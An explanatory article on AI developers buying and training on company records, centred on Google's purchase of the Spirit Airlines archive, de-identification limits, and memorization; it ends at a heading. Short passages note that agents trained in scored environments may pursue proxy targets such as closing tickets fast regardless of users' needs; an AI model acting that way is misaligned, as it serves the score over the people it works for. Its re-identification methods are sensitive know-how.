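# Training general AI models on regulated company records: data leakage and inherited corporate objectives

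## Why AI developers want company records, and how training uses them

Company records are the internal emails, chats, documents, tickets, code, transactions and personnel files that a business produces. For most of their history, few people besides auditors and litigants were interested in them. Since about 2025, AI developers have been buying them to train general models, which are large language models meant for many tasks and many users rather than for one company. Companies also train such models further on their own files, for their own use. Some of these records are regulated, meaning that a law or a regulator's rule restricts their use or disclosure. Customers' bank transactions, employees' medical notes and pilots' safety reports can fall under such rules.

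### What the records contain

Public text consists mostly of finished work, such as published articles and released programs, and seldom includes the arguments over drafts or the attempts that failed. Company archives keep these intermediate steps, usually scattered over several systems. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026) gives an example in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*. An IT ticket notes that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in Slack, a workplace chat service. An email contains the eventual fix, and GitHub, a service that stores code and its history, holds the change to the program. Together, these records follow the problem from the request through the diagnosis to the result.

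Developers want such chains because they are building agents, which are general models that operate software and carry out a task over many steps. An agent that handles a disputed invoice has to find the order, notice that two figures don't match, work out whom to ask, and recognize when the matter is closed, and a polished guide to accounts payable covers little of that.

Buyers' requests fit this explanation. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes* describes Handshake's offer to the reporter Jules Roscoe. Handshake, a job-search platform that now also supplies AI laboratories, offered $1,000 per "case", a set of at least fifty documents in three or more file types covering one news story from pitch to publication. It wanted the notes, the successive drafts, the editor's markup and any later correction, and called that progression "the single most useful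 thing a newsroom holds for us". Handshake was not seeking the published article alone, which anyone can read for free.

A shortage of public text is a more familiar explanation, and it probably matters, but it cannot be the main reason for buying the archives of small companies. An April 2026 Forbes article, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, cites Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, for the view that the laboratories had exhausted the public internet by late 2024. The research group Epoch AI was less definite. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). SimpleClosure, a leading seller of company archives, advertises more than 3 billion tokens from about 100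 companies in *For data asset buyers*. Since that is only about one token for every 100,000 in Epoch AI's estimate, the buyers are paying for a kind of text they cannot get elsewhere rather than for volume.

### How a model learns from text

Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does so with its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs through a text and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a text of *T* tokens it is

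$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A position where the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum; a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in the formula separates a general regularity (large refunds need a manager's approval) from a particular fact (the manager's mobile number). Learning either one lowers the loss, and most of the privacy trouble with company records starts there.

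### Four uses of a record

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge mixed collection. One company's mail would make up a tiny part of that collection, and the model might process each message only once. The model mostly retains general patterns, such as how people phrase a complaint or what tends to follow a missed deadline, but it can also retain some exact passages.

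Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, often with the same loss. Because the set is small and training may repeat it several times, a single email can change the weights much more than it would in pretraining. Many companies use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. For a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with nearly 16.8 million in *W*. Whatever the model learned from the records is then stored in *B* and *A*, which the company can detach and delete as long as nobody has merged them into *W*.

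A training environment, by contrast, is a simulated workplace in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. It is also called a reinforcement learning gym. In the login failure example, a builder loads copies of the ticket queue, the chat, the mailbox and the code as they stood before the repair, and gives the model the ticket. The model searches, writes messages and edits code. A checking program then tests whether the employee can log in and returns a score. Over many attempts, training makes the model more likely to repeat sequences of actions that scored well. The tasks need not be technical. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* mentions planning a birthday celebration for a colleague.

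In a training environment, company records provide the setting and often the correct answers used for scoring. Training adjusts the weights based on what the model itself wrote and did, rather than training it to predict the records' text. The weights should therefore contain fewer verbatim passages than after pretraining on the same records, although a model can copy a customer's name into its own messages and earn a good score for doing so. The model mainly retains habits from this training. If it scored well by closing tickets quickly, it will tend to keep doing so, whether or not that helped the people who opened them. A developer can also use the same environment only for testing, which leaves the weights unchanged.

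The fourth use, retrieval, involves no training. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant records and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. The model's weights do not change, so once the company deletes a record from the searchable store, later answers can no longer draw on it. However, a poorly designed search program can show a payroll file to someone with no right to see it. If the developer later trains on logs of these conversations, the retrieved records also reach the weights.

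The risk from a data leak depends a good deal on who trains the model. A developer that trains a model for public use exposes whatever the weights retain to millions of strangers, including the seller's former customers and competitors. The people in the records usually have no dealings with that developer and may not know that it has their messages. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use faces a narrower risk, because it already holds the records and its own staff are the main users. But the model can still reveal one department's text to another, such as personnel records to sales staff, and if the company gives customers access to the model, it can reveal that text to them too.

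### The market in 2026

Much of the supply comes from companies that have failed. SimpleClosure, which handles the legal and financial work of shutting down startups, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026. At launch, SimpleClosure fully supported source code but offered workspace data, its term for documents and communications, only in a trial version. In *Turn your startup assets into capital*, SimpleClosure now advertises information connected across chat, email, documents and design tools, which lets a buyer follow work from idea to output.

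The early prices come from Forbes. According to the passage beSpacific reproduces, Shanna Johnson, who ran the captioning company cielo24, sold thirteen years of Slack messages, emails and tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Forbes also reported, according to Gizmodo, that SimpleClosure had processed nearly 100 deals in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* cites the same article for a total of more than $1 million. If the total was close to $1 million, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000, and cielo24's sale was far from typical.

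By October the trade had grown. According to MIT Technology Review figures summarized in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Asset Hub had made over 150 deals and forecast that more than $10 million would go back to startups by the end of the year. That would average about $67,000 a deal if the number of deals stayed the same, and less if it rose. Keelan Miskell, the magazine's example, closed a crypto startup and netted roughly $25,000 for his code. He expected about $15,000 more for data from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack. A larger set of records does not always sell for more. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which buys records to build training environments, told the magazine that a single Slack archive with varied and searching conversations can bring a higher price than another firm's chats, mail and calendars combined.

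Brokers and data suppliers also approach companies that are still in business. 财联社 reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, offered the chief executive of the software startup Warmly up to $300,000 for chats, code history, project records, files and meeting transcripts. The offer came eight days after Warmly announced that HubSpot would acquire it, and he declined. In June 2026, Google invited some Android developers to sell it the code behind their apps, according to SmarterArticles, which cites 404 Media. The licence was non-exclusive, so developers could offer the same code to other buyers.

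micro1, which builds training environments, has the largest announced budget. It plans to spend $1 billion on company data within twelve months, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). The company's solicitation, *Monetize your company's operational data*, lists the material it wants by department, from reconciliations and approvals in finance to ticket workflows in customer support. It advertises more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership and more than $1 million for "highly unique" data, and seeks companies with at least 30 employees. Smaller firms can contribute in other ways. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information describes a heating and air-conditioning firm in Michigan with 14 employees, whose chief executive gives models tasks such as processing invoices and running payroll, then ranks the results for micro1.

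Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, found no reliable market average for a failed company's data, and advertised rates are not records of completed sales. The same article cites a court filing in which micro1 said it had completed more than 50 data transactions in 45 days, without naming sellers, prices or customers. Total spending is also hard to estimate. According to 财联社, Protege, a firm that helps companies judge whether they can sell their data, had handled at least $100 million in data deals by August 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Those deals may include data other than company records. Many buyers are intermediaries, such as Surge AI, Mercor and micro1, which supply the laboratories that train general models, so a record may pass through two or three firms before a laboratory trains a model on it. Some developers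 also bid directly, as Google did when it offered $10 million for the archive of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines.

Public evidence does not settle whether the records are worth the money. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes one alternative, a startup that pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations containing no real records. Ali Ansari, the founder of micro1, told Forbes that model developers need the noise of real workplaces to test models accurately. He may be right, but he sells environments and so has a commercial interest in the claim. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, cited by SmarterArticles, showed that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original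 data. This is a reason to value human writing in general, but it does not show that an airline's mail teaches an agent more than a good simulation would. The laboratories may well have run the comparison privately. Large purchases show that buyers expect a benefit, but that is weaker evidence than a measured benefit.

### The Enron emails

Outside researchers cannot study the archives sold in this market because the buyers keep them private. Their standard substitute is the email of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity and gas markets in the United States, obtained the messages while investigating energy price manipulation in the western states. It published them in 2003 without giving the employees a say. Most researchers use the version distributed by Carnegie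 Mellon University, which has about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers. This version omits attachments and some messages that its curators removed at the request of affected employees.

The collection contains real names, phone numbers, deals and quarrels, which makes it useful for experiments on what models memorize and reveal. But it is an imperfect stand-in for other company records. It has no linked tickets or code, the people who wrote the emails worked at an unusual company, and it has been on the web for over twenty years. EleutherAI, a research group, included it in the Pile, an open pretraining dataset from 2020. As a result, many models had already been trained on these emails before researchers used them in experiments.

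Training on records like these carries two risks. A model can store a passage from someone's mail and later reproduce it for a stranger. A model may also learn from records of people working towards a company's targets, such as shorter calls or fewer refunds, to pursue those targets where nobody asked it to.

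## Removing identities from company records: the Spirit Airlines sale

Before training begins, sellers usually try to deal with the first of these risks, the leak of someone's mail, by removing or replacing details that point to a person. This is called de-identification. If this works, a model that memorizes a message may still reproduce it, but nobody will be able to tell whose words they are. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. The sale of Spirit Airlines' archive to Google is an unusually well documented example of de-identification and of the argument over re-identification, because Spirit was bankrupt and had to file its contract with a court.

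### How de-identification works

A contractor starts with direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and employee numbers. A program can search for phone numbers by their regular pattern, but names have no such pattern, so the contractor uses a model that labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, a company or none of these.

Deleting every name would obscure who told whom and who approved what, and a model would learn little from the remaining text. Contractors therefore tend to replace names instead. If Maria Lopez becomes Employee 4471, the program has to make the same substitution where a colleague writes "Maria", where the address line has "mlopez", and where her team uses a nickname. It can keep a table of names and replacements, or compute each replacement from the name with a secret key. The contractor must withhold the table or key from the buyer.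 If the computation used no secret, anyone with a staff list could compute the replacement for each name and search for it in the data.

Company records have referential integrity when an identifier such as "Employee 4471" refers to the same person in the emails, the support tickets and the payroll. Much of the records' value depends on this consistency. In the login failure described earlier, a model can follow the repair only if it can tell that the employee who opened the ticket also confirmed the fix.

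Indirect identifiers are harder to handle. A job title, a workplace or a start date doesn't identify anyone by itself, but a few of them together often fit only one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. The contractor can delete such details or make them less precise, for instance by replacing a start year with a five-year range. An airline's dates are hard to disguise. If the contractor shifts every date by the same number of days, someone can work out the shift from one well-known event, such as the airline's last day of flying. If it shifts each person's dates by a different amount, the crew of a single flight no longer appear to have worked on the same day, so the data loses the links that the buyer wanted.

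### From 400 people to one

Suppose a personnel record lists Employee 4471 as a flight attendant who started in 2016 and works at a crew base of 400 people. In an email, Employee 4471 complains about a flight that diverted on 14 March. That flight carried four attendants from the base, and only one of them started in 2016.

| Detail | Where it appears | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the crew base | Personnel record | 400 |
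| Is a flight attendant | Personnel record | 250 |
| Started in 2016 | Personnel record | 20 |
| Worked the diverted flight | Email | 1 |

Neither record alone identifies Employee 4471. The personnel record leaves twenty candidates, and the email, which does not give a start year, leaves four. Because both carry the same label, a reader can combine them. A former colleague might recognize the employee at once, and a stranger could search the twenty attendants' professional profiles online and find that one had posted about the diversion. Whoever identifies Employee 4471 also learns who wrote every other message under that label, including messages that contain no identifying clues.

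The narrowing can be put in numbers. Singling out one person among *N* takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and a detail that cuts the candidates from *a* to *b* supplies $\log_2(a/b)$ of them. Here the three steps after the base itself supply

$$\log_2\frac{400}{250}+\log_2\frac{250}{20}+\log_2\frac{20}{1}\approx 0.7+3.6+4.3=8.6\approx\log_2 400.$$

Singling out one of the 175,658 employee records in Spirit's archive takes 17.4 bits of information, only about twice as much. Several years of one person's mail usually contains far more.

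Making the data less precise helps up to a point. If the record gave the start year only as 2015 to 2019, perhaps three of the four attendants on the diverted flight would fit. A table is *k*-anonymous when every combination of indirect identifiers in it fits at least *k* records, and a contractor can check a payroll table for this. Emails can't be checked the same way, because nobody can list in advance which remarks about a wedding, a knee operation or a delayed flight will help identify someone. Even with the wider range of start years, one more dated remark could narrow the three attendants to one.

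### What scrubbing programs miss

Software for removing identities misses even some direct identifiers. Dernoncourt and colleagues (2017), in *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks*, trained a program that found 97.4% of the identifying details in a standard collection of medical notes. That is a good result, but if each of 100 million emails contained three identifying details, missing 2.6% would leave 7.8 million in place. Workplace chat is probably harder to de-identify than medical notes because people misspell names and use nicknames, although programs have improved since 2017.

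A high score for removing names is weak evidence of how little a reader can still infer from the text. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin and colleagues tested what could be inferred by giving a language model scrubbed text and some harmless-looking background information, such as a person's routine social activities. A commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service failed to protect 74% of the information in a collection of patient descriptions drawn from medical examination questions. That figure is a share of the pieces of information, so it does not mean that three in four patients were identifiable.

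*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) describes a program that matches accounts belonging to the same person across two collections without real names. A language model extracts details from each account that might identify its owner, a search step finds similar accounts in the other collection, and the model then reasons over the best candidates and accepts or rejects a match. When the program was set so that 90% of its accepted matches were right, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none. One test used Hacker News members who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and such people may be easier to find than most. A flight attendant with no public writing would be harder to match, but a work mailbox contains much more information about its owner than a set of forum comments does. The bigger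 change is that re-identifying people from free text no longer takes an investigator hours for each person. That effort used to protect people whom nobody had a particular reason to look for.

### The auction and the schedule

Spirit stopped flying on 2 May 2026, during its second bankruptcy, and roughly 17,000 people lost their jobs. The company's list of assets for sale that month included airport slots, hangars, spare engines and flight simulators. Lowenthal and Black (2026) point out in *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* that the list had no entry for data, only a catch-all category for other intangible assets.

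Google won the auction for the data on 14 August with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor, the data supplier, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. The bidding depended partly on who would remove the identities. *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) describes the offers, drawing on a court filing by Dylan Friesner, Spirit's investment banker. Google opened at $5 million, with an outside firm removing the identities. Mercor offered $5 million on the same terms, or $7 million if it could use its own tools, and later raised that second offer to $10 million, matching Google's bid at that point. Friesner told the court that a documented and acceptable de-identification process might decide the outcome, and it probably did. Mercor's opening offers suggest that it valued access to the raw files at about $2 million.

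An asset schedule in the contract marks each kind of record as included or not included. PPC Land (2026) went through the August version row by row.

| Records | Number | August schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts since 2018 | 100,000,000 | Included |
| Microsoft Teams records | 500,000,000 | Included |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 | Included |
| Employee records, from 1986 | 175,658 | Included |
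| Payroll records | 3,426,618 | Included |
| Employee tax forms | 148,018 | Included |
| Passenger name records, from 2008 | 190,312,864 | Included |
| Customer profiles | 97,500,000 | Not included |
| Loyalty programme members | 50,200,000 | Not included |
| Customer call recordings | 30,865,471 | Not included |
| Disability service requests | 2,491,715 | Not included |

News reports conflict on which passenger data the sale included. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) quotes officials as saying that the deal covered booking and frequent flyer information. The August schedule leaves out frequent flyer accounts but includes passenger name records, the files an airline creates for bookings, which normally hold travellers' names, contact details and itineraries. Google was therefore to receive scrubbed booking data, and a booking without a name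 still has a route, a date and often a travelling companion. The revised November agreement excludes Spirit's customer list and personal data, but published descriptions do not make clear whether it still includes the scrubbed booking data.

The sale excluded the customer profiles, but Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to companies in hospitality or travel. Friesner told the court that Spirit was looking for a buyer.

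### The terms for scrubbing

The August contract stated that the assets contained nothing that could reasonably be associated with a consumer, except de-identified data. It also required a process for removing personal data before delivery. Spirit was to send the files to one or more outside firms "acceptable to or designated by Buyer". Google, the buyer, would pay for this work on top of the $10 million. Google could review and comment on the process, and the firm had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction.

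The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* brought these clauses to wider notice. Its headline slightly overstates them, because the contract also allowed Spirit to propose a firm for Google to accept. The article calls the terms standard commercial drafting, and Google had its own reasons to want careful work, since it would be blamed for a leak. Still, a contractor that needs the approval of a customer who wants the richest possible data has little incentive to remove more than it must.

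The certificate had to meet two US standards, whether or not the underlying laws applied to Spirit's files. The general standard, from the California Consumer Privacy Act, requires that nobody can reasonably use the data to infer information about a particular consumer or link the data to one. For health information, the contract used the federal medical privacy rule, which requires either removing eighteen listed kinds of identifier or having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate.

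The same clause required the contractor to do all this "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". In the crew base example, the preserved links between records let a reader join the personnel record to the email. The contractor can still de-identify the data by coarsening or deleting the details in the linked records, but the more links it keeps, the more it has to coarsen. Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* reports that experts doubted how useful the archive would be if the contractor purged too much.

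European regulators have adopted a stricter test. PPC Land notes that under guidelines the European Data Protection Board adopted in July 2026, data is not anonymous if someone could use it to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, even without isolating that person's record or linking it to outside information. Linked company mail would be hard to anonymize under this test, and the Spirit contract did not require certification against it.

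Google itself has argued that truly anonymizing search data is all but impossible, according to Alan Chapell, a privacy attorney quoted by PPC Land. The company made that argument while resisting orders to share the data with competitors, so it is a litigation position rather than a measurement. When the European Commission examined Google's first proposal for sharing such data, it found that the anonymization had removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique search queries. Office mail differs from search queries, but both are free text in which rare details identify people, so office mail is probably not much easier to anonymize.

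Google also had to promise not to re-identify anyone intentionally. It could pass the data on if each recipient made the same promise. The contract did not limit the number of these transfers or require anyone to disclose them.

### What bankruptcy law protects

Spirit used Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep control of its property under a judge's supervision. Section 363 of the Code lets the company sell assets outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing, and the company uses the proceeds to pay creditors. The judge mainly asks whether the sale has a sound business reason and whether the process was fair. Buyers like these sales because they can take the assets free of other parties' claims.

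They also move quickly. Spirit filed notice of Google's winning bid at 10 p.m. on Friday, 14 August, and objections were due at 4 p.m. the following Monday, which left 66 hours, mostly over a weekend. According to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*, members and staff of the flight attendants' union had discovered the plan in the bankruptcy papers that month.

Congress added a privacy safeguard to section 363 in 2005. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personally identifiable information, the company may sell that information only in two cases. Either the sale follows the policy, or the court has had a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed and has found that no one has shown that the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman is an independent person who can advise the judge on what consumers could lose or gain and on ways to reduce the harm.

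The safeguard depends on the Bankruptcy Code's narrow definition of personally identifiable information, which covers only what an individual gave the company to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. A passenger's phone number qualifies, but a flight attendant's phone number, tax form or medical note does not, because she supplied it as an employee. This definition may explain the statement in Friesner's filing, relayed in August by Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026), that the data contained no personally identifiable information. In the ordinary sense of the term, this could not be true of 100 million unprocessed emails. It could be true of the files after scrubbing, or under the Code's definition.

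The ombudsman in Spirit's case reported in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, and recommended approving the sale with passengers' personal information excluded. That was reasonable given what the law requires an ombudsman to consider, but those requirements don't cover staff. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap, where Lowenthal and Black practise, made the same criticism in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, saying that the Code's privacy rules have gaps, especially for employees.

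### The objections

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, filed a limited objection in August, and the court put off the hearing from 19 August to 9 September. The union asked the judge to exclude all information about flight attendants. Its main argument, in a passage that Willing quotes, was that the privacy terms were written with consumers in mind, while most of the sensitive material concerned employees. It also argued that the requirement to keep records linked would let Google infer information that the contractor had nominally removed.

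The contract did not spell out that employees counted as consumers. California's act defines a consumer as any resident of the state, including employees, so a certificate under its standard might have protected some of Spirit's workers, but most of them lived elsewhere.

On 1 October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the union. *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written by two EPIC lawyers, explains the reasoning for a general audience. Staff messages can contain discussions of illness, religion or plans to organize against management, and people wrote them without knowing they would become training material. Even with names removed, people may be identifiable once someone combines the messages with other records. The lawyers' strongest argument is that employees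 could not enforce the protections in the August contract. They had no part in choosing the contractor or checking its work, and because they were not parties to the agreement, neither they nor their union could sue if Google or a later recipient broke the promise not to re-identify them.

A week later 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit. The Office of Representative Hoyle (2026) published the letter. It made six requests:

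- exclude employee information as far as possible, including timecards, payroll and training records;
- agree on a de-identification method with the affected workers;
- keep extra protection for sensitive records even after de-identification;
- have an independent reviewer examine the employee data, with enforceable limits on later use;
- ban the profiling of identifiable groups of workers;
- leave out material from voluntary safety programmes, in which crews report hazards in confidence.

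The signatories warned that someone could identify individuals or small groups by combining messages with operational records, crew base and employment history, as the search among the 400 people does. Their concern about groups goes beyond re-identification, because a buyer could learn that attendants at one base called in sick unusually often without being able to name any of them. A test that checks only for named individuals would miss this.

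Google gave much the same answer throughout. In August it told Fortune (2026) that the data would contain no personal identifying information of the kind that concerned the union. In October, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) quoted the company as saying, "We are not looking to buy any personal information from Spirit." An independent third party would exclude or de-identify such information before Google received anything. There is no reason to doubt that Google wanted the workflows and not the workers' identities, but whatever Google intended, the objectors were asking how well the scrubbing would work and who could act if it failed.

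### The November terms and the judge's approval

By October the hearing had moved again, to the 14th, according to MediaPost's *Google, Spirit Face Congressional Pushback Over Data Sale* (2026). It took place in November, after the parties filed a revised agreement on the 9th. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) announced the next day that the objections had been withdrawn.

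The new terms excluded whole categories of records from the sale. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, lists medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) adds safety and disciplinary records and identification documents. Google would still receive most of what it had wanted, including millions of emails and Teams chats, the software, and data on revenue and operations.

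The remaining files would go through a stricter de-identification process than Spirit had planned. The contractor must assess the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records. An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data. Google has to keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment, and not knowingly identify or try to identify anyone.

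These measures help protect the employees. Removing payroll and personnel files takes out many of the structured fields, such as start dates, that make it easy to narrow down who a record describes, and the reviewer does not answer to Google alone. But the exclusions work by type of file, and people also discuss their pay, illnesses and disputes in email. A flight attendant who mentions her tenth anniversary at the airline reveals her start year. The November filing also describes a process intended to preserve the links among the records still in the sale, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The employees' protection therefore depends largely on a risk assessment that the public has not seen, including what error rate the contractor accepts and whether it tests the files against a current language model. Arjun Bhatnagar,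 who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the danger grows each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset. He sells privacy services, but his point holds, because someone who steals the data is not bound by a promise not to re-identify people.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. The same day, the union filed a notice making its withdrawal conditional on a court order substantially matching the revised proposal. If a court order includes those terms, the judge can enforce them, which would partly answer the complaint that employees cannot enforce the promises.

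It is less certain whether the sale has been completed. Smalley quotes a court filing that says the judge found the de-identification procedures comply with data protection law, so a written order may well exist. But neither her article nor Airways Magazine's, both dated 18 November, reports that the court had entered a signed order or that the sale had closed. Google's statement to Fortune in August that it had "acquired" part of the dataset was premature. The transfer is likely to come well after the ruling, because the contractor and the reviewer must do their work before Google receives the files.

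### What removing names cannot do for business secrets

All of these safeguards concern people, so a contractor could remove every trace of Spirit's employees and passengers and still leave its commercial secrets in the records. For example, replacing two negotiators' names with employee numbers would not remove the secret discount they negotiated.

Besides about 30 million lines of code, Spirit's schedule lists fare data, financial models, board presentations, potential deals, litigation files and contracts showing the changes each side proposed. Spirit was selling its own secrets, which it has little use for now that it is defunct. But some of the secrets belong to its suppliers, lenders and former negotiating partners, which are still in business. Lowenthal and Black mention one objector who argued that the sale improperly included its intellectual property. The August contract left that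 risk with Google, which took the data as is. Spirit promised that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, but not that using them would avoid infringing someone else's rights.

Replacing company names protects identities less well than replacing personal names, because each record could refer to fewer companies. The attendant in the example could have been any of 400 people. Only two manufacturers make engines for the Airbus A320neo, which Spirit flew, so one more detail in a contract with "Supplier 12" for those engines would identify the supplier. Changing the engine type as well would hide the supplier, but it would also spoil the maintenance records that refer to it.

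Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in source code. Spirit's archive includes the full history of 372,585 changes, so a password deleted from the current version is still in an older one. Scanning programs find keys with a standard format fairly well, and a company can cancel any key it knows about, but an ordinary-looking password is easy to miss.

The dependable way to protect most business secrets is to exclude them, as the unions got medical files excluded. That requires someone to know where the secrets are in an archive of hundreds of millions of messages, whose writers are mostly gone. Google has to keep the files it receives confidential, but how much this protects the secrets depends on whether a model trained on the files can repeat their contents.

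## How a model memorizes records, and how this is measured

A model can reveal a phone number or a secret discount that scrubbing missed to strangers only if it can reproduce that text. Memorization is the storage of particular training text in a model's weights, so that the model gives this text unusually high probability. Extraction is getting a model to output text it has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats memorization as the broader term, because someone who holds the weights might recover stored text by means other than prompting.

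### Why a model stores an account number

A model can lower its loss, or prediction error, on most office prose by learning general patterns. For example, it can learn from thousands of emails that "attached" often follows "please find" without memorizing any of them.

A model can't learn to predict a random account number from other emails, because they contain other numbers. Suppose the number has ten digits, each a separate token. A model that has learned only that a digit comes next gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, so every digit adds 2.3 to the loss sum and the whole number adds 23. That contribution can fall towards zero only if the weights store these particular digits, which amount to $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33$ bits of information. If the bank computes the last digit from the other nine, as a check against typing errors, the model can learn that rule and store nine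 digits instead of ten.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested when models learn a rule and when they memorize answers. They fine-tuned small models on invented job applications, each with a "portal number" determined by six details in the file through a rule the text never stated. They then asked for the number, giving only the applicant's name and application ID, so a right answer had to come from memory. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes over the data and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized each applicant's number instead.

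In another of their experiments, 20 of 2,000 applications asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. The models memorized these answers far more strongly than when they trained on the 20 applications alone, because training lasted longer. Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-back text no longer falls. With only the 20 applications, this happened after one pass, since there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the other 1,980 applications kept that loss falling for several more passes, and each pass repeated the 20 random numbers. An account number in an otherwise routine email is repeated in the same way, because the routine text determines how long training lasts.

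### Repetition, passes and model size

Each time a string appears in the training data, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the model slightly more likely to produce it, while training on other text partly undoes the change. The model therefore tends to memorize strings that recur. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which models stored about 1 bit per parameter (a single weight) when each fact appeared 100 times in training, and about 2 bits when each appeared 1,000 times.

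Each extra pass over a dataset shows the model every example again. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as it took to reach the lowest loss on held-back data, then levelled off. Small datasets increased memorization, since each example made up a larger share of the training. A high learning rate, which means larger changes to the model's weights after each batch, also increased it.

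Larger models can store more, and among models pretrained on the same data, they memorize more, as the Enron results below show. The effect is less clear in fine-tuning. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training at the point where loss on held-back data was lowest, model size made no consistent difference to memorization. Size had a clear effect only when they trained for longer.

### Why company archives repeat themselves

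Even if a developer trains a model on an archive only once, the model may process the same passage many times. In a thread of ten emails where each reply quotes everything before it, the first message appears ten times. If the archive includes the mailboxes of five participants, it holds fifty copies. An employee who sends twenty emails a day with a phone number in the signature produces about 5,000 copies of that number in a working year. Ticket systems often email the full history of a case after each update, and people forward the same contract or spreadsheet to one colleague after another.

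Ten thousand invoices made from one template may share every word except the customer, the amount and the account number. The model soon learns the shared wording. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the details that differ, and the model can reduce that loss only by memorizing them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) that the Enron collection contains substantial duplication, and that the Pile, the open dataset described earlier, includes the collection without removing the duplicates. They don't say how much of the duplication comes from threads, signatures or forwarded files. Other companies' archives probably contain similar duplication, which would carry over into the training data unless the developer removed it first.

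### How much a model can hold

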